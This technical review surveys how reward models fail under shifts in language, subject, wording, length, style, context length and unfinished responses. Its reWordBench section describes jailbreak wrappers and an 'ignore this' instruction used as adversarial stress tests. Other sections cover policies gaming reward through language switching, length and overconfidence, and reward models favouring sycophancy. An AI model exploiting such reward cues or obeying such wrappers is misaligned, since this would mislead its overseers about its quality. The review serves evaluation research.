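Accuracy doesn't change when both scores in a pair rise or fall by the same amount, so Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, compared the scores themselves. They used four reward models with linear heads and four prompted judges to score the same content in English and 22 of the M-RewardBench languages. Both kinds of model gave higher scores in languages with less text online. For the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's average score and its share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, was −0.81. Hindi, Arabic and Hebrew had some of the highest average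 scores, and English had the lowest. Uneven translation quality may account for some of the differences, because Gureja and colleagues made the translations by machine, although Zhou and colleagues describe them as professional human work.

A single cut-off score for all languages lets through very different shares of responses in each. When Zhou and colleagues set the cut-off at the median, acceptance rates differed between languages by up to 43 percentage points, and by up to 34 points even where pairwise accuracy was above 95%. On safety questions, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B ranked 93% of pairs correctly in English and 87% in Ukrainian, but 23% of the English responses passed the cut-off, compared with 67% of the Ukrainian ones. For a prompt asking why free speech leads to hate speech, the model ranked the pair correctly in both languages, but the worse response, which accepted the premise,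 scored −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian.

The Bradley–Terry loss permits this because it leaves the general level of scores free for each prompt, and therefore for each language. But the prompted judges, which grade on a fixed scale from 1 to 5, showed the same tendency, with differences of 0.4 to 0.5 points, so the loss can't be the whole explanation. Zhou and colleagues suspect that models give higher scores when they are uncertain. Languages that were harder for the base model to predict did get higher scores. Within a single language, though, harder chat responses tended to get lower scores. Language also still helped predict the score after the team controlled for difficulty, so the cause remains unclear.

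Adjusting the scores separately for each language reduced the gap in acceptance by 61% on average. This requires software that detects the language, which can misidentify mixed text. In a test with Hindi content wrapped in English, a standard detector labelled 44% of the prompts as English. Under the English cut-off, 75% of the responses passed instead of the intended 50%.

Zhou and colleagues also warn that a policy in reinforcement learning might get more reward by switching languages. They did not test this, because they translated the prompt and response together. If the extra score comes from the Hindi prompt, every answer to that prompt gets it, so the policy gains nothing by switching. The policy would benefit only if a Hindi answer to an English prompt scored higher than an English one.

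### Other subjects and other preferences

A change of subject can reduce a reward model's accuracy far more than a change of language, depending on the base model. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained three ordinary reward models as baselines for a new method. They used different base models but trained all three on UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset.

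| Base model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 97.3% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.2% | 46.3% | 68.0% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 94.3% | 38.3% | 50.2% | 79.3% |

The three models score within three points of one another on ordinary chat, which is closest to the training data, and 12 to 21 points apart elsewhere. A developer who tested them only on chat would have had little reason to prefer one over the others.

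The Safety section differs from chat in subject and in what counts as a good answer. A model trained on helpfulness ratings may well give a correct refusal a low score. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested this kind of change directly by keeping the responses the same and changing what the user wants. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote four prompts, each suited to one response. In one case, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suited a request for a precise legal definition, while a casual, wordy one suited a community safety workshop for teenagers. Each prompt also had two paraphrases.

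Each response is the right one for exactly one prompt, so a reward model gains nothing from favoring some responses regardless of the prompt. A model that ignored the prompt would rank the four responses in the same order every time. Over the four prompts, it would get 6 of the 12 comparisons right (50%) and pick the right response once (25%). Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which had the highest pairwise accuracy of the 24 reward models, averaged 70.0% on the comparisons and 49.2% on picking the right response.

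| Subject | Pairs ranked correctly | Right response picked from four |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 73.1% | 56.1% |
| Safety | 73.2% | 53.4% |
| Writing | 67.7% | 45.2% |
| Reasoning | 65.9% | 42.0% |

Qwen3-235B, a judge almost thirty times larger, did about as well when asked to rank all four responses at once (69.8% and 49.3%). However, it gave the same ranking for all three phrasings of a prompt only 16% of the time, compared with 58% for the Skywork model. Small changes in wording can therefore change the judge's ranking even when its average accuracy is competitive.

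Zhou and Li checked the Reasoning solutions for correctness, so the responses differ only in style. They suggest that a derivation leaves less room for stylistic differences, so the low Reasoning figures don't show that maths and code are unfamiliar to these models. The benchmark's other weakness is that language models wrote the tailored prompts and the responses. The researchers inspected a random 20% of the cases by hand but did not test whether real users would make the same choices.

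### Rewording familiar pairs

The responses can also become unfamiliar while the subject, the language and the user's wishes stay the same. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 transformations to RewardBench pairs, each meant to preserve which response is better. Nine use fixed templates, such as adding quotation marks, a web address or an instruction to ignore part of the prompt. Ten imitate noise and rewording in real use, including paraphrases, typing errors and speech-recognition mistakes. The other nine apply to particular subjects. Four of these alter Python code, one alters the format of maths answers, and four wrap harmful requests in jailbreak prompts, which are instructions meant to make a chatbot drop its rules.

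The tests covered ten leading models from late 2024, seven with linear heads and three generative judges. Several transformations pushed at least one model below 50%.

| Transformation | What it changes | Models below 50% | Lowest accuracy (same model before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add "# bad" to each line of the correct code and "# good" to the wrong code | Responses | 8 of 10 | 10% (96%) |
| Add the other response's code after each program's end | Responses | 7 of 10 | 13% (86%) |
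| Jailbreak with a story about an amoral computer | Prompt | 3 of 10 | 12% (91%) |
| Jailbreak with an amoral chatbot character | Prompt | 2 of 10 | 8% (91%) |
| Shift every letter of the prompt by 2 places (Rot-2) | Prompt | 1 of 10 | 19% (92%) |
| Shift every letter of the prompt by 13 places (Rot-13) | Prompt | 1 of 10 | 28% (92%) |
| Put the better response before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | Prompt | 1 of 10 | 44% (87%) |

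More ordinary changes lowered accuracy less. For Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 91% to 75% after paraphrasing, to 84% after swapping neighbouring letters in half of the words, and to 89% after deleting a single word. Replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, which a reader would hardly notice, reduced the accuracy of at least eight of the ten models to between 51% and 63%.

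Some changes even improved accuracy. Adding empty phrases such as "and true is true" raised QRM-Llama3.1-8B's accuracy from 71% to 83%. The linear-head model that was most accurate on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations.

### Which changes preserve the ranking

A drop in accuracy after a transformation counts against the reward model only if the better response is still better. This is clearer for some transformations than for others. There is a strong case for it when the maths format is changed in RewardBench, where every correct maths solution puts its final answer in a box and every wrong one puts it under a heading. Swapping the two formats doesn't affect which solution is correct, but it reduced the accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B from 95% to 73%, so at least some of that model's original accuracy came from the format.

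The test with code comments is more debatable. The program still works, but an answer that labels each of its correct lines "bad" is worse for someone trying to learn from it. When Wu and colleagues added "# bad" to both programs, nine of the ten models scored 88% or more, so the low scores came from the misleading contrast between the labels. The test with extra code is fairer, since Python never runs anything after the final return statement. It is also demanding, because both responses contain the same two pieces of code and differ only in their order.

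The ranking for the coded prompts holds only for a reader who can decode them. The printed example of the Rot-2 prompt wrongly describes the code as a shift of 13 letters, which would make decoding harder. Even so, being unable to read the prompt wouldn't obviously explain a model's fall to 19%, far below guessing.

Automatic rewording carries the most risk of changing a text's meaning. For some transformations, the team required a similarity of at least 0.7 between the old and new text, as measured by a language model, but this doesn't guarantee that the meaning stays the same. In one of the team's examples, the better answer to a request for two ocean animals changes from "Dolphin and shark" to "Dolphin in Shark" after conversion to speech and back. Srivastava and colleagues also argue that paraphrasing can accidentally change an answer's content. Some of the losses on reworded text therefore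 probably come from errors in the benchmark, and the losses from fixed templates and swapped formats are firmer evidence.

### Training on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues also tried to make a reward model less sensitive to wording. They trained it on HelpSteer2, a set of conversations with numerical ratings, and had Llama-3-70B-Instruct paraphrase each response. The loss for a response y with rating s and paraphrase ỹ was

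loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

The first term pulls the score towards the rating, and the second penalises any difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase. The team set α to 10.

| RewardBench section | Standard training: original → transformed | Paraphrase penalty: original → transformed |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
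| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

On Chat Hard, the penalty reduced the loss of accuracy on transformed pairs from 16.6 points to 8.7. More than half of that improvement came from a 4.2-point fall in accuracy on the original pairs, while accuracy on the transformed pairs rose by 3.6 points. The loss also shrank on Safety, but the penalised model was less accurate on both original and transformed pairs, so the smaller loss is no benefit. The gains on transformed Chat and Reasoning pairs are clearer. HelpSteer2 contains no dedicated coding or maths data, so the Reasoning result shows some transfer to other subjects.

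The penalty also helped with changes that the reward model was not trained on, sometimes more than it helped with paraphrases. On Chat Hard, the average loss from the other transformations fell from 17.1 points to 8.9, while the loss from paraphrasing fell only from 6.6 to 6.4. Adding the paraphrases as ordinary training examples, each with the original's rating, helped less and left an overall loss of 12.9 points.

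### Why unfamiliar responses do more damage

In LeVine and colleagues' test, translating the summaries lowered accuracy about three times as much as translating the prompts. A mismatch between the two languages can't explain this, because a French prompt with English summaries is as mismatched as an English prompt with French summaries. Accuracy was also lowest when the prompt and summaries were in the same foreign language.

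A better explanation comes from splitting a score into three parts:

r(x, y) = a(x) + b(y) + c(x, y)

Here a(x) depends only on the prompt, b(y) depends only on the response, and c(x, y) reflects how well the response suits the prompt. In the difference between two scores for the same prompt, the first part cancels:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = [b(y₁) − b(y₂)] + [c(x, y₁) − c(x, y₂)]

An unfamiliar prompt can distort a(x) by any amount without changing the ranking, and it does not affect b(y). Unfamiliar responses can distort both b and c, by different amounts for each response. Suppose the better response should score 1.5 points higher, but unfamiliar text adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 to each score. If the two errors are independent, the worse response scores higher about 30% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, because most of the error comes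 from the shared prompt, the worse response scores higher only about 5% of the time.

How much protection this gives depends on how much the ranking relies on b(y), the part of the reward that doesn't depend on the prompt. A fluent summary may score higher than a garbled one regardless of the original text, which would explain why the DeBERTa model did fairly well with random prompts. In RMGAP, b(y) doesn't help, because every response is right for one prompt and wrong for the other three.

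An unfamiliar prompt can also distort c(x, y) by different amounts for the two responses, and then the errors don't cancel. Putting a copy of the better response in the prompt reduced URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B's accuracy from 87% to 44%. Encoding the prompt in Rot-2 reduced GRM-Llama3-8B's accuracy from 92% to 19%, although both responses stayed the same.

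## Response length and style

Length and style mostly affect b(y), the part of a score that depends only on the response, so they can determine which response scores higher regardless of the prompt. They also tend to change once a policy starts training, which causes response shift even if the prompts stay the same.

### How length becomes a cue

People often prefer the longer of two answers, sometimes for the good reason that it contains more information. Suppose the longer response wins 55% of the training pairs, and length is the only difference a reward model can detect. The model minimizes its loss by scoring the longer response 0.20 points higher, since σ(0.20) = 0.55. A bonus that small would have little effect in a model that judged content well. But length is much easier to detect than correctness, and if the model has learned little about content, the bonus can decide most comparisons.

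In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets, starting from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. WebGPT contains human choices between long answers to questions. Stack contains technical answers with upvotes as the preference label, and RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote some answers under instructions to be unhelpful. In each dataset, the longer answer was preferred only slightly more often than the shorter one, yet the reward models' scores correlated strongly with length. The team then used the reward models to train policies by reinforcement learning.

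| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average answer before → after training (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting policy, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting policy, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

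The third row comes from sorting answers into 20-token length groups and comparing each group's average score before and after training. On WebGPT, scores hardly improved among answers of the same length, and almost all of the gain came from longer answers. Improvement at the same length made up a larger share of the gain on Stack, probably because the starting answers were already close to the maximum length.

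The last row comes from policies whose reward measured only how close an answer came to a target length, such as 156 tokens on WebGPT. They did about as well as the policies trained with a reward model. The judges were language models standing in for people, and they may also favour long answers, but that can't fully explain the result. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting policy gave longer answers on WebGPT than the length-only reward did (141 tokens compared with 118) but won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to lengthen its answers by adding detail.

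Balancing the training data by length reduced the correlation between reward and length on WebGPT from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above guessing. On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62. Another intervention in the same study cut the correlations by a third to a half without reducing accuracy, so these reward models didn't need to rely on length as heavily as they did.

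### From rewarding verbosity to penalising it

Developers have since curated their preference data to remove this bias, and some have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tests five reward models with linear heads. Three are Skywork-Reward-V2 models, built on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B. The fourth is a Llama-based model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and the fifth is an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, like the one in LeVine and colleagues' translation test.

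Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct made 100 attempts at each problem in GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and the team picked one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The same model then rewrote the correct solution to be at least two or three times longer while keeping its answer. The correct solutions averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184 and the verbose rewrites 477. An unbiased reward model would rank the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often whether it saw the original or the verbose rewrite.

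| Reward model | Concise correct solution beats incorrect one | Verbose correct solution beats incorrect one |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Ai2 Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The DeBERTa model does no better than guessing when the two solutions are about the same length, so its 83.7% accuracy reflects length rather than mathematical correctness. The four recent models have the opposite bias. The Ai2 model scores an incorrect solution above a correct one 44% of the time when the correct solution is verbose, compared with 19% when it is concise. Many readers would also prefer the concise solution, but that preference shouldn't outweigh correctness. Some of this difference may come from mistakes that the small language model introduced while rewriting the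 solutions.

The recent models don't always penalise length. On RewardBench 2, they all still tend to score longer responses higher, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. These figures pool different prompts, and some prompts may get both longer answers and higher scores. Fein and colleagues also drew 64 answers to each prompt from a small Llama model and compared only answers to the same prompt. On chat prompts, the correlation between score and length was slightly positive for the three Skywork models (0.07 to 0.13) and slightly negative for the Ai2 model (−0.06). On maths problems, it was within 0.03 of zero for all four. The penalty therefore seems to matter for solutions nearly three times the usual length, but hardly at all within the ordinary range.

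### Hedging, answer order and familiar styles

Fein and colleagues tested how reward models score hedged answers by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of answers to questions from four benchmarks. A reward model that can do the task should score a correct answer at least as high as the same answer with a hedge, and score both above any wrong answer. It should score a wrong answer higher with the hedge than without it, because the hedged version is less misleading.

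The reward models' rankings were far from this order. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one wasn't, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points, with drops ranging from 9.4 points for the DeBERTa model to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. On maths questions, the Skywork Llama model ranked a hedged correct answer above a plainly stated wrong one only 27% of the time. Given hedged and plain versions of the same wrong answer, it chose the hedged one in fewer than 1% of cases. A policy trained on such scores would be rewarded for stating guesses as facts. The one exception was the Ai2 model on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions, where it chose the hedged version of a wrong answer 63% of the time.

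The order of the options in a question also affected the scores. The team moved the correct option through positions A to D and measured how much accuracy varied. On maths questions, the standard deviation across positions was 28 points for the DeBERTa model and 8 to 17 points for the recent ones. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it was at most about 5 points for the recent models. When the options appeared in a sentence instead of a list, the DeBERTa model favoured the last option and the recent models favoured the first.

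For style, the team measured whether a response was more typical of one language model than of others. They computed s_m(y | x), the average log-probability per byte that language model m gives to response y, and subtracted the median of the same quantity for nine other language models:

Δs_m(x, y) = s_m(y | x) − median of s for the other models

They did this for ten language models and 4,800 responses to real user prompts, then correlated the result with the reward. The average absolute correlation was only about 0.1, which corresponds to roughly 1% of the variation in reward rankings. Some correlations were larger. Text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got higher scores from all five reward models (0.18 to 0.37), and text typical of the older Llama 2 chat models got lower scores from the three Skywork models. Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models can memorise which language model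 wrote an answer, which could produce such a pattern. But Qwen2.5 is also a stronger model than Llama 2, and these correlations can't separate the effect of its style from the effect of better answers.

### Projecting a bias out of the hidden state

Fein and colleagues propose a correction that needs no retraining. They first collect responses that differ in the unwanted feature but answer the same question in the same way, such as the verbose and concise correct solutions. They run the reward model on each response and record h, the hidden state that goes into the linear head. Then they average the hidden states of each kind, subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length 1:

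p = (mean h, verbose − mean h, concise) / ‖mean h, verbose − mean h, concise‖

When the model scores a new response, they remove the part of its hidden state that lies along this direction:

h′ = h − α(p · h)p

The constant α sets the strength, and α = 1 removes that part completely. If w is the list of weights in the linear head, the new score is

r′ = r − α(w · p)(p · h)

The factor w · p is how much the head rewards movement along the direction. It is positive for a model that overrates verbose answers and negative for one that underrates them, so the same step corrects both errors. To remove several biases at once, the team first makes the directions perpendicular so that they don't subtract a shared component twice.

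| Reward model | Accuracy gap (verbose minus concise), before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | +34.2 points | +0.8 |
| Skywork Qwen3 0.6B | −11.8 | −3.0 |
| Skywork Qwen3 8B | −13.9 | −3.1 |
| Ai2 Llama 8B | −25.0 | −6.4 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | −7.5 | −5.5 |

For the recent models, the gap shrinks because accuracy on verbose solutions rises, by 19 points for the Ai2 model. For the DeBERTa model, it shrinks because accuracy on these solutions falls from 84% to 47%; removing the cue doesn't give the model any ability to judge the mathematics.

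The same method almost eliminated the average penalty for hedging a correct answer, leaving between −3.6 and 1.8 points. It also removed some of the legitimate preference for a direct answer. Before the correction, the Skywork Llama model always scored the plain correct answer above the hedged one on maths questions that it ranked correctly, but afterwards it did so only 60% of the time. The effect on answer order varied between models. On maths questions, the DeBERTa model's standard deviation across positions fell from 28 points to 4, while the Skywork Llama model's stayed at about 8.

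On RewardBench 2, the length correction lowered average accuracy from 70.1% to 69.3%, and no model lost more than about two points. Its benefits in best-of-64 selection were modest. On maths problems, the average accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but essentially all of that gain came from the DeBERTa model. The four recent models changed by 0.2 points or less, as one would expect if their length penalty hardly affects ordinary solutions. For chat prompts, the team computed a new direction from the longest and shortest chat answers. After adjusting for length, the new selections did better than the baseline for four reward models and worse for the Ai2 model, where their win rate was 46%.

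The method failed on sycophancy, the tendency to reward agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model ranked correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models scored the user's wrong answer highest in 24 to 63% of cases. Removing an "agreement" direction generally reduced agreement with correct suggestions as well as wrong ones. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of tasks, the Skywork Qwen3 8B model's agreement with wrong suggestions fell from 37% to 16%. But on questions it had ranked incorrectly, the share of cases where a correct suggestion helped also fell, from 57% to 17%. For the Ai2 model on maths questions, agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 76% to 89%. Fein and colleagues also expect a single direction to fail for the styles of particular language models, because the signal is mixed with content and varies with the prompt.

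### When a correction creates another error

Longer or more heavily formatted answers are sometimes better, so correcting for length and formatting can lower the scores of better answers. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested this on RM-Bench, where the better answer is the more stylish one in the Easy part and the plainer one in the Hard part. One existing method uses local regression to estimate how scores depend on length, then subtracts the estimate. It raised the accuracy of FsfairX, a reward model based on Llama 3, from 50% to 80% on the Hard part but lowered it from 88% to 60% on the Easy part. Overall accuracy stayed at 71%.

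Shinoda and colleagues' own method finds neurons whose activity tracks length, paragraph breaks, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks or bold text, and holds those neurons at their median activations. It mostly avoids the trade-off, but its effects on RM-Bench are small. Accuracy on the Hard part rose by two points for one reward model and fell by one point for the other.

Correcting one bias may also push a policy towards another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) call this bias substitution in *Reward Bias Substitution*, which shares three authors with *One Bias After Another*. They argue that features such as length, confidence and sycophancy are correlated with one another and that each carries some information about quality. If a policy can no longer raise its score through one of these features, it may do so through another.

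They tested this by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the Skywork Llama reward model and subtracting a penalty proportional to length. The strongest penalty was 8 points per 100 tokens.

| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC; 0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
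| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test with open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the changes. Hedging is a plausible link, because hedges add words and reward models already give them low scores. But the experiment doesn't show that overconfidence caused the loss of accuracy. Stated confidence rose only slightly, and a policy penalized for length may also have less room to work towards an answer. Accuracy on multiple-choice MMLU questions did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly. Because the experiment tested a plain length penalty, it is not direct evidence against projection.

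Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a fixed test set cannot rule out substitution. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy for a reward r is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

where π_ref is the starting policy. The policy's eventual answers therefore depend on where it started as well as on the reward. The proof uses one reward model, one correction and one test set, but four starting policies. The correction improves true quality in two cases and fails to do so in the other two, and in one case of each kind it also shifts another unwanted feature. The starting policy plays no part in scoring the test set, so every test result is identical in all four cases, even if the tester knows the true quality of each response.

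Developers can tell the cases apart by optimising a policy before and after the correction and comparing the quality of its answers and their other features. This test follows almost directly from how Lamparth and colleagues define the cases. It requires a trustworthy measure of quality and a list of features to watch, and a bias that isn't on the list can still go unnoticed.

A survey found that none of 30 published works on reducing bias reports enough to rule out substitution, though this doesn't mean that all 30 methods fail. The survey team did find failures when it retested the local regression method on the five reward models from *One Bias After Another*. The average correlation between score and length across all chat prompts fell from 0.32 to 0.04, but among answers to the same prompt, the correlation became negative for all four recent models. On maths problems, best-of-64 accuracy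 with the Ai2 model fell by 3.6 points. Projection did better, improving results for four of the five models on chat prompts.

Another group's results suggest that substitution is avoidable, at least among the features the group measured. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits the weights of the linear head to reduce its dependence on several attributes, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy. For each new dataset, the method picks the attributes that most affect the scores. Across five reward models, it raised average accuracy by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points on three tests of stylistic bias. The largest gain brought accuracy only from 33% to 51%, on pairs where style and human preference conflict.

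The team then trained two small policies, each once with the original reward model and once with an edited version. Training with the original increased Qwen3-4B's average answer from 274 to 331 words, while training with the edited version increased it only to 285. The edited version also led to less sycophancy in both policies, and Claude Sonnet 5, acting as judge, rated answer quality about the same or higher. Liu and colleagues were not replying to Lamparth and colleagues, and this comparison doesn't cover stated confidence or factual accuracy, which got worse under the length penalty.

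### Failing to read long text

A length preference is a different problem from an inability to process long text. The recent reward models could easily process the verbose maths solutions in full but still scored them too low. When a prompt is very long, such as a question about a book, a model may miss the passage that shows which response is right. This causes an error in c(x, y), the fit between response and prompt, while a length preference distorts b(y). Projecting out a length direction would therefore not help the model find the passage.

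In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) built Long-RewardBench to test this second problem. Its 1,900 items have contexts of up to 128,000 tokens and cover document questions, summaries, safety, citations, code, mathematics and learning from examples in the prompt. The evaluator picks the better of two responses in 1,000 items and ranks two to four responses in the other 900. The team ranked the responses with automatic measures, such as overlap with a reference text. They produced plausible but worse responses by having a language model answer after they had removed useful passages, cut the context short or added distracting text.

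The team first tested four generative judges with 8 to 70 billion parameters on questions about a single document and on synthetic reasoning tasks. Most did well when the context was under 1,000 tokens, and one was nearly perfect on document questions. At 4,000 tokens, all four scored below 50%, and none scored consistently above 50% at any greater length. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 0% on the reasoning tasks at 128,000 tokens.

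The results on pairs from the full benchmark are less uniform.

| Judge | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9% | 56.5% | 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61.4% | 64.2% | 80.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 74.9% | 32.8% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.9% | 23.4% | 25.2% |
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | 65.4% | 16.8% | 0.8% |

All five judges are above 50% at 4,000 tokens, so the collapse at that length in the first comparison doesn't occur on every kind of task. Comparing judges at one length is safer than comparing one judge across lengths, because the mix of tasks changes with length. Summaries and safety questions make up most of the shortest items, and the longest include no safety questions. That may be why two of the judges do best at 128,000 tokens.

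A judge can score far below 50%, worse than random guessing, without reliably picking the worse response. Tang and colleagues found two common patterns in the failures. In one, the judge doesn't follow the required output format, so its verdict doesn't count, or it gives a verdict with no basis in the context. In the other, its written explanation supports one response but its verdict names the other.

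A reward model with a linear head can't make formatting or explanation errors, because it outputs only a number. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which penalised verbose maths solutions in Fein and colleagues' test, ranked between 59% and 83% of pairs correctly in each of the seven areas. Its unweighted average was 73%, compared with 59% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Much of the judges' trouble with long contexts therefore seems to come from producing a valid verdict, although the Skywork model still made many mistakes.

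The team tried two standard ways of extending the context window of Con-J-Qwen2-7B, a judge designed for 32,000 tokens. Both somewhat improved its results on long contexts, but they lowered its accuracy on the original RewardBench and left it with a strong length bias at 128,000 tokens.

Tang and colleagues propose training the judge in two stages. The first addresses the lack of reliable labels for very long contexts. They extract the passages that matter for a question, have a strong model judge the responses using only those passages, and then put the unrelated text back. The judge trains on the full-length context, with the strong model's verdict as the label. The second stage targets contradictions between explanations and verdicts. Several strong models score each response separately, and the judge learns to prefer explanations that agree with the majority's ranking.

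On pairs with 128,000 tokens of context, this training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 25.2% to 87.0% and Con-J-Qwen2-7B's from 0.8% to 73.9%. At 4,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B gained about six points and Con-J-Qwen2-7B gained nothing. On the original RewardBench, Qwen3-8B fell from 81.5% to 78.1%, while Con-J-Qwen2-7B barely changed. Adapting the method to two reward models with linear heads raised their average scores on Long-RewardBench by only two to three points, and the Skywork model's accuracy on pairs of summaries fell from 80.5% to 73.5%.

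## Truncated and unfinished responses

Many of the responses that reward models score are unfinished. Guided decoding scores an answer while the language model is still writing it, sometimes after every token. Early rejection reduces the compute needed for best-of-N by scoring many drafts part-way through and abandoning the worst. In reinforcement learning, the policy may reach the length limit before it finishes a response. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes training with a limit of 8,000 tokens, which cut off about 40% of responses in the first training steps. Most reward models have learned only from complete responses, so unfinished ones are a form of response shift.

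### What the score of a prefix should mean

The beginning of a response is called a prefix. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, defines its ideal score as the expected score of the finished response:

r(x, y₁…ₖ) = E[r(x, y) | x, y₁…ₖ]

The expected score of an unfinished response is an average over its possible continuations, so it depends on which policy writes the rest. Suppose the prompt asks whether 91 is prime, a correct answer scores 3 and a wrong one scores −2. A policy has written "Let me check the divisors:" and will reach the correct answer 80% of the time. The prefix should score 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 2 = 2. If a weaker policy continued from there and was correct only 40% of the time, the same prefix should score 0. If the response ended there, it would not answer the question, and a good reward model would score it below −2.

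Training on whole answers doesn't directly constrain the score a model gives to a prefix. The Bradley–Terry loss for this prompt depends only on the scores of the two finished answers, 3 and −2, so it would be the same whether the prefix scored 2, 0 or −40. Prefix scores still aren't random, because the network computes them with the same weights as final scores.

How the developer reads the score also matters. A typical reward model is trained on its output at the end-of-text marker, so reading the output partway through an answer applies the linear head to a kind of hidden state it was never trained on. Adding the marker to the fragment avoids this, but then the input looks like a finished answer that stops abruptly.

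### Guiding generation token by token

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, analysed what this gap does to guided decoding. The methods they studied leave the language model unchanged and rate each candidate for the next token, v, by

log π_ref(v | x, y₁…ᵢ₋₁) + β · r(x, y₁…ᵢ₋₁, v)

where β sets how strongly the reward counts. Their first theorem states that a reward model trained on whole responses may assign any value at all to a prefix. In their extreme example, every prefix scores zero and only the finished response gets a real score. Decoding is then unguided until the last token, although the reward model fits its training data perfectly.

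One proposal is to train reward models on prefixes instead of full responses. This method cuts both responses in a preference pair to the same length and assumes that the beginning of the preferred response is also preferred. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, σ(r(prefix 1) − r(prefix 2)) provably equals the probability that a response starting with prefix 1 beats one starting with prefix 2.

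The probability in this guarantee refers to continuations in the preference data, which other models may have written, not to those of the policy being guided. The loss compares only prefixes of equal length, so adding a constant to every score at a given length does not change the loss. It also does not affect the choice of next token, but it can change the ranking of drafts of different lengths. There may also be no set of scores that gives the right probabilities. Suppose prefix A leads equally often to final scores of 10 and −10, B always leads to 0, and C always leads to −5. A beats B half the time, so the two need equal scores. But B beats C 99% of the time and A beats C only about 50% of the time, which is impossible if A and B have equal scores.

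Guided decoding with such a model also does not reproduce the policy that RLHF would have trained. Rashid and colleagues show that each token's probability is proportional to a ratio of two RLHF policies, one for prefixes of the new length and one for prefixes a token shorter. Matching a single policy would require averaging exp(β · r) over every possible continuation, whose number grows exponentially with length. That average also favours prefixes with risky outcomes. With β = 1, a prefix that always leads to a score of 2 averages 7.4, while one that leads to 5 with probability 0.3 and otherwise to 0 averages 45.2, even though its expected score is lower (1.5).

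In experiments, training on prefixes helped on some tasks. The table shows the average score a separate reward model gave to 100 finished responses per task. ARGS is an existing method that uses a whole-answer reward model and always takes the top-rated token.

| Method | Reddit summaries | Dialogue | General chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided sampling | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
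| Prefix-trained, top-rated token | 2.06 | −0.97 | 0.21 |
| Prefix-trained, sampled token | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best of 10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

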